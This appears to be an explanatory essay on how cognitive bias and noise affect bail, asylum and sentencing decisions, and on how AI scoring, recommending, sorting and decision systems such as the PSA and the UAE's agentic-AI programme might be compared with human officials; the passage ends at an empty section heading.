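# The psychology of official decisions and the AI systems that advise on them or make them

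## Cognitive bias, official decisions and the roles given to AI

Judges set bail, caseworkers grant or refuse benefits, immigration officers rule on asylum claims, and ministers choose policies. Many of these official decisions depend on a guess about something the official cannot know, such as whether a defendant will come back for trial. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people make such guesses and where they go wrong. Governments have begun to give part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). In public offices, that term covers anything from a points table with nine entries to a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers in ordinary language.

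The bail hearing is a good running example because researchers know more about it than about almost any other decision of this kind. After an arrest, a judge can release the person until trial, demand a cash deposit, or order detention. A released person may miss the court date or commit a new crime, but detention takes away a person's freedom, perhaps for months, when they might have done neither.

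### Heuristics, bias and noise

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one, usually by leaving out some of the information. Judges who set bail say that they weigh many factors, such as the pending charges, criminal record, employment and local ties. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with two factors gave the best fit to the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. The rule was non-compensatory, meaning that once a decisive factor pointed one way, nothing else about the defendant could outweigh it. Dhami later found the same pattern in data from two British courts. A good fit shows that the rule reproduces the judges' decisions, but does not prove that they consciously followed it.

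Nothing so far shows that the two-factor rule is a mistake. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement, in a predictable direction, from a standard of correctness, and nobody can identify one without first stating the standard. Suppose an asylum judge who has granted three claims in a row becomes more likely to refuse the fourth. If the office assigns cases at random, their order carries no information about their merits, and the fourth claim should have the same chance of success whatever the judge decided before it. Here the standard comes from probability theory, and the judge has departed from it in a predictable direction. Psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the article that made the study of such errors famous, traced it to a belief that chance corrects itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence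 from sequences of rulings that judges occasionally commit it.

A bail judge who detains far more people than her colleagues do is not necessarily biased. She may estimate the risks as they do but be more afraid of a false negative (releasing someone who goes on to do harm) than of a false positive (detaining someone who would have done none). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make this point about conservative and progressive judges, whose differences in severity can reflect a preference between the two kinds of error rather than a failure of reasoning. To call her biased, a critic would have to show that she overestimates the risks or that the law prescribes a different balance between the two errors.

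Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, gives the example of judges who punish the same crime with a month in prison, a year, or seven years. Kahneman's account of how noise and bias combine is a single equation:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

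Suppose the right sentence is 12 months and three judges give 10, 14 and 18. Their average is 14, so the bias is 2 months, and its square is 4. Their sentences are 4, 0 and 4 months from that average, and the mean of the squares of those distances is about 10.7. The total is 14.7, which is also the mean of the squared distances from 12. Most of the error in this example is therefore noise. A reform that moved the average to 12 without changing the spread would remove little more than a quarter of the total error.

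An auditor needs to know the right answer to measure bias, but can measure noise by showing several officials the same file and seeing how much their decisions vary. Kahneman's definition of noise applies to organisations that want their officials to decide consistently. If the court is one of those, the gap between the severe bail judge and a lenient colleague is noise, even when neither of them is biased.

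### The dispute over the standard

Tversky and Kahneman measured people's judgments against logic and probability theory. In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group believed that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, while the other believed that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by a factor for how strongly the evidence points one way. Both groups read the same sketches, so this factor was the same for both, and the first group's odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times the second group's, which is the ratio of their starting odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70). But both groups gave essentially the same answers. They judged by resemblance to a typical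 engineer and ignored the make-up of the pool, even when the sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession. When they had no sketch at all, they used the proportions correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman said that heuristics are generally quite useful but sometimes produce severe and systematic errors.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argues in *The rationality wars* (2024) that researchers on heuristics and biases wrongly treated a set of mathematical axioms as a universal norm for how individuals should decide. He does not find this view in the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of the theory behind the axioms, and he reports that Savage, another founder, dismissed it. The axioms suit a lottery, where one can list every outcome and its probability, but nobody can make such a list for a defendant's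 next six months. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier conclude in *Heuristic decision making* (2011) that how well a heuristic works in an uncertain world is an empirical question. They add that a rule using less information can give more accurate judgements than one that weighs and adds all the information, for instance when outcomes are hard to predict and there are few past cases.

The error equation helps to explain this apparent paradox. A formula with twenty weights, estimated from a few hundred past cases, will partly fit chance features of those cases, so another few hundred would have produced different weights. A rule with two factors always misses some real patterns, but it hardly changes from one sample to the next. The error added by its extra bias can be smaller than the error it avoids by varying less. This is what Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) mean when they write in *Homo Heuristicus*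 that a biased mind can handle uncertainty more robustly than an unbiased one.

Both sides accept that people use shortcuts and that shortcuts often work, but they disagree about what proves an error. Tversky and Kahneman treat a violation of Bayes' rule as enough, while Gigerenzer would want evidence that the shortcut does worse than other methods in the setting where people use it.

Researchers can try to meet that second demand for bail decisions, because missed court dates and new arrests leave records. If a two-factor rule predicts these outcomes as well as a fuller model does, on defendants whose data were not used to build either, then leaving out employment is not a bias by the standard of accuracy. It may still be unlawful, since a statute can require a judge to consider facts that do not improve prediction. Asylum decisions are harder to assess because often no later event reveals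 whether a claim deserved to succeed. A critic can then appeal only to logic, law and consistency between cases, so the older kind of test, with its fixed rules of probability, has a larger role.

### Five roles for AI

AI systems in government differ in how much of the decision they leave to the official. In four of the five roles below, the system is a decision aid, meaning that the official receives its output and then decides. In the fifth, the system makes the decision itself.

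A scoring system only estimates how likely something is. COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument that the American company Equivant sells to criminal justice agencies, scores how likely a person is to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name it and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as the prominent examples in the United States. Equivant documents little of how COMPAS works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is close to a weighted sum of facts about the person. Most risk assessment instruments in use around the world also appear to rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

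A recommending system also proposes what to do. The PSA turns nine factors into a risk score, and courts can attach advice to that score. In one setting that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the judge could choose release on a signature, a small cash bond or a large one, and the PSA supplied a recommendation. To turn a score into a recommendation, somebody has to pick a threshold, such as whether a 20% chance of a new offence justifies a large bond or whether it takes 45%. A lower threshold catches more of the people who would offend but burdens more of those who would not, and no dataset can settle how to weigh one against the other.

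Sorting systems determine which cases reach an official, and in what order. On the American border, for example, surveillance towers made by Anduril detect objects in camera images, classify them as likely to be a person or not, and alert border agents. The Department of Homeland Security lists the system in its inventory of AI uses but does not class it as high-impact, reasoning that it only sends alerts. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude is right on that narrow point, which also applies to less conspicuous sorting systems, such as one that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks. Officials are unlikely to notice a case that the system never raised, although they can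 correct a false alarm.

Summarising and drafting systems change what the official reads or signs. The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched a "Customer Happiness AI Agent" in May 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, it gives service staff rapid access to the information they need to answer the public. This is closer to looking things up than to drafting a ruling, but it affects decisions in a similar way because staff work from whatever the system retrieves.

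The last role is deciding alone, and the UAE has announced the most ambitious plan for it. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, presented a framework to move half of government sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. Agentic systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only returns an answer. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it.

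How much these systems will decide is less clear than the headline suggests. The sheikh used the words "without human intervention" to describe what AI models can do today, and in the same speech he called AI a partner "to support decisions". Four agents were launched in May, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Media Office described most of them as helping staff. By August the official Huda Al Hashimi was using the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" for the programme, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy that the Cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*,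 Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, says that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, and that trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The official wording has moved towards AI-assisted services. The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, which means little unless someone first measures how accurate they are now.

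Critics assumed the plan would do what the April announcement said. In a commentary that month, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called it reckless and pointed to earlier failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019 for debts that a Royal Commission later found neither fair nor legal. In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms replaced nurses in assessing how much home care disabled people needed, and some people suddenly lost between 20% and 50% of their care before courts intervened. These cases show how widely one faulty rule can affect the public when no official checks its results, but they are weaker evidence about a programme whose first agents mostly assist staff.

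### The bail hearing in symbols

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that makes the differences between judge and machine easier to see. Let $Y$ be what the judge wants to predict, for instance whether the defendant will miss the court date. Three kinds of input bear on the prediction:

- $X$, the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history;
- $U$, facts that the judge can see and the machine cannot, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo;
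- $\varepsilon$, cues that carry little or no information but may sway the judge anyway, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

The machine's prediction is $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$, and the judge's is $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $f$ and $g$ are their ways of turning information into a prediction. The judge has additional useful information, $U$, but is also exposed to misleading influences, $\varepsilon$. She cannot easily tell the two apart in court, because remorse belongs to $U$ and demeanour to $\varepsilon$, and she sees both in a person's facial expression.

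Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call $\varepsilon$ "noise", but here $\varepsilon$ is an input and noise, as defined above, is a pattern in the output. A judge's fatigue can cause noise because it comes and goes, while an irrelevant cue that pushed every judge the same way would cause bias. Two judges with identical inputs can still disagree because each has her own $g$.

Three questions follow: whether the tool's prediction $\hat{Y}_M$ is close to $Y$, whether its errors are smaller than those of the judge's prediction $\hat{Y}_H$, and whether the judge makes better decisions with the tool than without it.

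A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A tool can predict much better than a coin toss and still be less accurate than a judge who makes good use of $U$. Suppose instead that the tool is right about 70 of 100 defendants and the judge is right about 65. If she follows its advice only when it matches what she already thought, she stays at 65. If she overrides it (departs from its recommendation) mainly when $U$ gives her good reason to, the two together can do better than 70, but if she overrides it because of $\varepsilon$, they can do worse than the tool alone. The result depends on how people treat advice from machines. Some rely on it too heavily (automation bias), and others discount it even where it is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion).

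A tool that is right about only 60 of the 100 defendants is less accurate than the judge, but it could still help her if it makes mistakes about different defendants than she does and she has some way of telling when to rely on it.

How to evaluate a system depends on its role. A summary of the case file contains no $\hat{Y}_M$ to compare with $Y$. Its makers can check it for errors and omissions, but its value to the court depends on what judges decide after reading it. A system that decides alone has no judge's decisions to improve, so it can be justified only by comparison with the judge it replaced. That comparison must include the loss of everything in $U$ that nobody entered in the record.

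## Measuring how officials decide without AI

To find out whether a tool improves its bail decisions, a court needs a measure of those decisions from before the tool arrived. It can run an experiment in which officials judge the same files, or it can analyse the decisions in its records. In an experiment, the court can control what the officials see, but no real defendant's freedom depends on their answers. The court's records avoid that problem because they come from real hearings, but the hearings differ from one another, which makes the decisions harder to compare.

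### Running a noise audit

In a noise audit, many officials judge the same files without consulting one another. The auditor first picks a judgement that the office makes often and that has a countable result, such as a prison sentence in months, a bail amount, or a yes or no to an asylum claim. To measure bias as well as noise, the office also needs a right answer for each file. In sentencing, a panel of senior judges could agree on these answers before anyone sees the results.

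The files should resemble the ones that officials get at work. Uhl and Pickett (2025) point out in *Noise in judicial decision-making* that earlier researchers mostly gave short invented cases to small, mixed groups of judges who had nothing at stake. A judge who spends five minutes on such a case may answer carelessly, and the auditor will then count the carelessness as noise. In a mixed group, veterans may also be consistently milder than newcomers, and an auditor who has not recorded each official's experience cannot separate that systematic difference from the rest of the variation.

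Uhl and Pickett found a better test in a Polish examination for future judges. All 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to choose a sentence and justify it in writing, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would agree on the type of punishment only about 39% of the time. Even candidates who chose the same type often differed on the amount, and prison terms ran from a few months to several years.

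Years of work alongside colleagues might narrow that spread among sitting judges. Uhl doubts that judges know about it, since the harshest judge in a district can assume that everyone else decides as she does. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) found a similar blind spot when they gave 252 Florida trial judges a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but 69% of the judges wrote 10 cents. Those who made this mistake guessed, on average, that 91% of their colleagues would get the puzzle right, while those who solved it guessed 65%. An office therefore learns little about its own noise by asking its officials whether they tend to agree.

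The Polish examination had only one file, so it cannot show whether a severe candidate is severe in general or only about that crime. An audit needs a range of files, and every official should judge all of them. The auditor should shuffle the order for each official, so that they do not all reach the same file when they are tired.

Officials should also see some files again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones and with the names and incidental details changed. If they recognise a repeat, they may copy their earlier answer, and the audit will understate how much their decisions vary. Asking officials at the end whether any file seemed familiar is a safer check for this than looking for identical answers, which can also occur because officials who pass sentence favour certain numbers. In *Criminal sentencing by preferred numbers* (2020), Dhami and colleagues found that a small set of "common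 doses" accounted for over 90% of sentences in each jurisdiction they examined.

### What the error equation adds

Suppose that five officials read one of these files and set sentences of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 17 months, where the agreed standard is 9. Their mean is 11, so the bias is 2 months. The sentences lie 5, 3, 1, 3 and 6 months from that mean. The squares of these distances add up to 80 and average 16, and the noise is the square root of 16, which is 4 months. The equation from Kahneman's work then gives:

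$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2 = 2^2 + 4^2 = 20$$

Training that made every official two months more lenient would remove the bias and reduce the error from 20 to 16. A guideline that halved each official's distance from the mean, but left the mean at 11, would reduce the error to 4 + 4 = 8. The guideline would reduce the error three times as much as the training, even though the officials would still be two months too severe on average. Doing both would reduce the error to 4.

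These results depend partly on the decision to square the errors, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The official who set 17 months accounts for 64 of the 100 squared months in the total. If the office counted months of error without squaring them, the average would be 3.6 both before and after the training, because the training would move the two harshest officials closer to the standard, move the two mildest away from it by the same amount, and leave the fifth one month off, as before. The guideline would reduce the average to 2.2. Both measures also treat a month too many as exactly as bad as a month too few, which a defendant or a victim might dispute.

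Five people are also a small sample of an office. To estimate the noise among all its officials, a statistician would divide the 80 by four rather than five and take the square root, which gives about 4.5 months. That estimate would still have a wide margin of error.

### Severity, ranking and the official's day

The office cannot work out what to fix from a single noise figure. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) popularised a division into three parts, which The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* sets out. Level noise is the difference between officials in average severity. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how officials respond to particular kinds of case, so that they rank the same files differently. Occasion noise is the variation in one official's decisions from day to day.

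Suppose that two officials each read a theft file and a fraud file twice, some weeks apart, and set these sentences in months:

| | Theft file | Fraud file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 4, then 6 | 14, then 16 | 10 |
| Official B | 10, then 12 | 12, then 14 | 12 |
| Both | 8 | 14 | 11 |

Official B is more severe overall. Each official's average is one month from the joint average of 11, so the square of the level noise is 1. Each reading is one month from that official's own average for the file, so the square of the occasion noise is 1 too.

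If the officials differed only in severity, A would average 7 months for theft and 13 for fraud, one month below the joint figure both times. In fact A averages 5 and 15, which is two months away from what severity alone predicts, and B is two months away in the opposite direction. The square of the stable pattern noise is therefore 4, and the whole division is:

$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{stable pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2 = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6$$

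Two thirds of the squared noise in this office comes from A's harshness towards fraud and B's harshness towards theft. Telling B to be more lenient overall would not reduce that part. With real data, the auditor would fit a random-effects model, which divides the noise in the same way but allows for the chance day-to-day variation that remains in an average of two judgments. Without repeat judgments of the same case, the auditor cannot separate this variation from an official's stable views about particular offences, and will mistake the effect of a bad afternoon for a settled opinion about fraud.

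Real judges also swap places in this way. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) summarises research by Henrik Sigstad on more than 2,900 cases that panels of judges decided in five settings, including the US Supreme Court, the Norwegian Court of Appeals and an appeal court in São Paulo. In up to 50% of the cases where the judges disagreed, the generally stricter judge was not on the stricter side. Sigstad could observe each panel's vote on a case only once, so some of these reversals may be occasion noise rather than lasting differences of view. He also found that the reversals largely cancel out in studies that compare the effects of strict and lenient judges, so those studies remain usable, but the reversals still affect individual defendants.

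### Experiments on judges

Researchers test for a particular bias by changing one irrelevant detail in a case file and giving the two versions to randomly chosen groups. Anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, is the easiest bias to test for. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges considered a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. The judges given the higher demand imposed sentences almost 8 months longer, which is more than a third of the difference between the demands, even though the demands came from a computer science student rather than a real prosecutor.

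*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) found that legal professionals' sentences moved towards a demand even when it contained no information about the crime. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack told one group that the demand was random, and had another group produce it themselves by throwing dice. A judge therefore can't explain away the effect by saying that a demand normally contains some information about the crime. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9, and the average sentence for a shoplifter was about 5 months after a 3 and about 8 months after a 9.

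Civil judges respond to anchors as well. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked judges how much they would award a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a truck hit his car. A group of 37 judges heard that he wanted "a significant monetary payment" and awarded an average of $808,000. Another 38 heard that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks and awarded an average of $2,210,000. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference in averages.

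A low number also lowered awards. In a similar case, some judges first had to rule on a motion that the claim fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. All but two saw that the motion had no merit. Yet the 50 judges who ruled on it went on to award an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the 66 who never saw it.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was. Guthrie and colleagues described to judges a court's sanction against a prisoner who had filed a hopeless lawsuit, and told each judge that one of three results had followed on appeal. They then asked which of the three had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the sanction, 81.5% chose that result as the most likely. Only 27.8% of those told that the court had thrown the sanction out thought upholding it had been most likely.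 If the information had made no difference, the shares of judges who picked the result they had been told would have added up to about 100% across the three groups, but they added up to 172%.

The same researchers did not find this bias in a different task. Some judges had to decide whether to let a police officer search a car that smelled of drugs. Others had to decide whether to admit evidence from the same search after it had turned up ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. Of the judges who did not know what was in the car, 23.9% considered the search lawful, compared with 27.7% of those who did, a difference well within chance. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches made the judges think more carefully, or that judges think more carefully when asked for a ruling than when asked for a prediction. Both explanations are guesses made after the result.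 If the one about prediction is right, the bias could also affect bail decisions, which require judges to predict.

Judges also have trouble with the kind of probability that a risk score expresses. In one problem, a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secure 1 barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90% of those break loose, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 would fall through carelessness and 999 without it, so the chance that carelessness caused this accident is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the right range, up to 25%, but about as many chose the range above 75%. Those who chose the high range had apparently confused the chance that a carelessly secured barrel falls with the chance that a fallen barrel was carelessly secured. The judges still did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom got a nearly identical medical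 problem right.

Several of these tests come from *Inside the Judicial Mind*, for which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich questioned 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference. The study also tested framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. All five errors it tested had a significant effect. *Judging by Heuristic* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2002), a shorter account, adds that judges were less prone than other groups to framing and to reading probabilities backwards, but just as prone to anchoring and hindsight. For *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (2018), Rachlinski and Wistrich ran eight framing studies with more than a thousand judges and found that framing does influence how they evaluate legal cases.

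These experiments show that legal training does not make judges immune to these errors. They are less useful for estimating how large the errors are in court, where lawyers argue back and a higher court may review the result. An office that wants a figure for its own work should vary an anchor in its own files, such as the prosecutor's demand, and measure how much the decisions change.

### What court records can add

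Officials in real records don't decide identical files, as they can in an experiment, but random assignment can partly make up for that. If a computer randomly distributes asylum claims among the judges in an office, each judge should receive about the same mixture of strong and weak claims. Large differences in their grant rates must then come from the judges. If an office grants 30% of claims and two of its judges have decided 100 each, chance alone will seldom separate their grant rates by more than about 13 percentage points.

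Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several studies that found extreme variation between asylum judges even though cases were assigned at random. The best known, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), reported that Colombians had a 5% chance of asylum with one immigration judge in Miami and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Before trusting a comparison like this, an auditor should check that assignment really was random, for instance by testing whether every judge's caseload has a similar share of applicants with lawyers.

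Grant rates capture only differences in severity. Two judges who each grant 30% of claims may grant them to quite different people.

Researchers can also test whether the order of cases affects decisions. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) looked for the fallacy in American asylum rulings. Across all 150,357 decisions, judges were only about half a percentage point less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one, and the evidence for this was weak. The effect grew to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues excluded judges with extreme grant rates and compared only claims of the same type on the same day. Among these cases, judges were about 5.5 points less likely to grant a claim after two grants in a row than after two refusals.

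Narrowing the sample makes sense because a judge who refuses nearly everyone has little room to react to the last case. But the 3.3-point figure comes from about a sixth of the decisions, so applying it to the whole system would overstate the problem. The cause is also uncertain. It may be the gambler's fallacy, but Chen and colleagues could not fully rule out that a middling claim looks weaker after a strong one. Judging a claim by that contrast would still be an error, because applicants have no control over whose case comes before theirs.

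Researchers can also use records to find which facts drive decisions. Dhami did this by fitting two-factor rules to bail decisions, and others have found similar gaps between what judges say they weigh and what predicts their rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni, judges setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In American trademark cases, courts claim to apply tests with as many as thirteen factors, but Beebe found that they appear to use two. Ebbesen and Konečni's result matters most for a baseline because, if judges already follow the prosecutor, a new tool will be competing with the advice they get now.

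### The parole boards and their meal breaks

The most famous result from court records also shows why such records need careful reading. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who sat on parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65% of their requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then fall back on the easy option of refusing.

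This reading assumes that the cases before and after a break are similar. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeed less often at any time of day, so the success rate would fall towards the end of a session even if the judges never tired.

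Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account, but the cases might differ in other ways. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show how differences in case length could contribute to the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. He argues that the original study overestimated the effect of fatigue.

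Judges may well decide worse when they are tired, but the parole data cannot show how much worse. An office that wants to measure this effect can randomize the order of the files in its own audit, so that weak cases do not cluster at the end of the session.

### Politicians and civil servants

Politicians and civil servants have less often been the subjects of such experiments, but the results so far give no reason to think they avoid the standard errors. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave the same choices to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to members of the public. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors. They were more likely than the public to continue a failing project because of what they had already spent on it, and they stuck more closely to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Some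 of this might make sense for a politician who would lose votes by admitting a mistake, but it is still an error if the project is judged by what it will achieve from now on.

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about the performance of public services. The politicians tended to misread figures that went against their views on public and private provision. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of those views, which the researchers had expected it to reduce.

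*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports a similar pattern among staff of the World Bank and the British Department for International Development. These officials responded to framing and sunk costs, and they interpreted data in line with their ideology, even though their job was to give impartial advice. Discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of the errors in a further experiment. A ministry whose staff already discuss their judgements should include that discussion when it measures its baseline, or it will credit a new system with improvements that came from the discussion.

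### Strict judges and mistaken judges

A measured difference between two officials can still be a difference in values. Suppose that a bail judge thinks a defendant has probability $p$ of doing harm if released. Let $C_{FN}$ be how bad she considers it to release someone who does harm, and $C_{FP}$ how bad she considers it to detain someone who would have done none. If she wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should detain when

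$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

A judge who considers wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad has a detention threshold of 50%. One who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If both put the risk at 30%, only the second will detain the defendant, though neither has made an error of prediction.

An audit should ask each official to estimate the risk as a probability, because decisions alone don't show why officials disagree. Officials who give the same probability but decide differently disagree about values. If their probabilities differ, at least one of them is wrong about the risk. Being asked for a probability may change how people decide, so some officials should give only a decision, as a check. Officials may also adjust the probability to suit a decision they have already made, and the auditor can look for that by comparing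 their estimates with what later happened to released defendants.

A judge can be stricter than others without having a lower threshold for detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ideology can distort how judges evaluate evidence, and that in one comparison with a model, the extra people stricter judges detained came from across the whole range of risk. No single threshold can explain why a judge detains someone at 25% risk and releases someone at 60% when both might do the same kind of harm. A better estimate of risk might help that judge. If two judges agree that the risk is 30% but disagree about detention, only a rule on how to weigh mistaken detention against mistaken release can settle the disagreement.

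## Judging whether a model would decide better than officials

An audit can show a court how often its judges disagree and how far their risk estimates are from what happens. A model would make mistakes too, so the court still has to find out whether it would make fewer than the judges. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1950s, mostly on tasks where the comparison is easier than it is for bail decisions.

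### People against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person reads the facts of a case and combines them in his head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the person or better.

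*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 8. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate. The experts' experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the formula when the information included an interview, which casts doubt on the assumption that judges predict better when they have met the defendant.

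The meta-analysis also found 65 ties, and its results cannot determine which method to use when the two are equally accurate. A court might prefer a judge, who can hear the defendant's side and give reasons, or a formula, because it treats identical files identically.

### Why a crude formula can win

A simple formula can forecast better than an expert. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended formulas that give every fact the same weight. The designer picks a few relevant facts, puts them on a common scale, decides whether each one raises or lowers the forecast, and adds them up. In one of Dawes's examples, students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of graduate students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The equal-weight formula had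 a correlation of 0.60.

Dawes also described formulas that researchers fitted to each student's own predictions, to copy how that student usually weighed the facts. These formulas reached 0.50. They used only information the students had, but they applied each student's policy the same way every time.

A short calculation shows how much consistency can contribute. Suppose that a judge's usual way of weighing the facts, applied without variation, would give forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. On real days she is tired, or the last case is still on her mind, and this random variation makes up 36% of the variance of her forecasts. The correlation of her actual forecasts with the outcome is then

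$$0.5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.4$$

A copy of her policy gets back to 0.5 by removing the variation, but it keeps all her biases. If she gives too much weight to the charge, the copy will too.

Equal weights also work because facts such as earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates tend to go together, so moderate changes in their weights hardly alter who ranks as riskier than whom. Leaving the weights equal also avoids the errors that come from estimating them on a few hundred cases. *Psychological AI* describes how designers have applied the same idea to bail. Their method for predicting missed court dates selects a few facts, fits a regression and then rounds the weights, giving up precision in order to predict better.

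The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula of this kind. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) set out its points table in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. For example, a 30-year-old man might be arrested for theft with another charge pending, one earlier conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. He would get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for the risk of missing court, which is level 4 of 6, and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points for the risk of a new crime, which is also level 4. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a version that recommended release on a signature if both levels were below 5. If the man were 22, his age would add two points to the second score and raise it to level 5, and the recommendation would change to cash bail.

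### The broken leg

Meehl saw an exception for rare but decisive facts. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but this one fact outweighs all the others.

Judges do come across such facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of court data from Harris County in Texas, took cases that had similar records but ended differently and compared the records with the judges' written reasons. In some cases, somebody had filled in a form wrongly. In others, the defendant had a criminal history in another county, which the local database did not cover. In a third group, the judge had relied on details that came up at the hearing. For example, one judge granted release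 partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, which was not in the data.

The broken-leg exception is useful only if people can recognise when it applies. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly always keeps a man at home. A judge who finds a defendant shifty may feel just as sure that the formula is wrong, with much less reason. If she sets the formula aside whenever she feels this way, she brings back the variation it removed.

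### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

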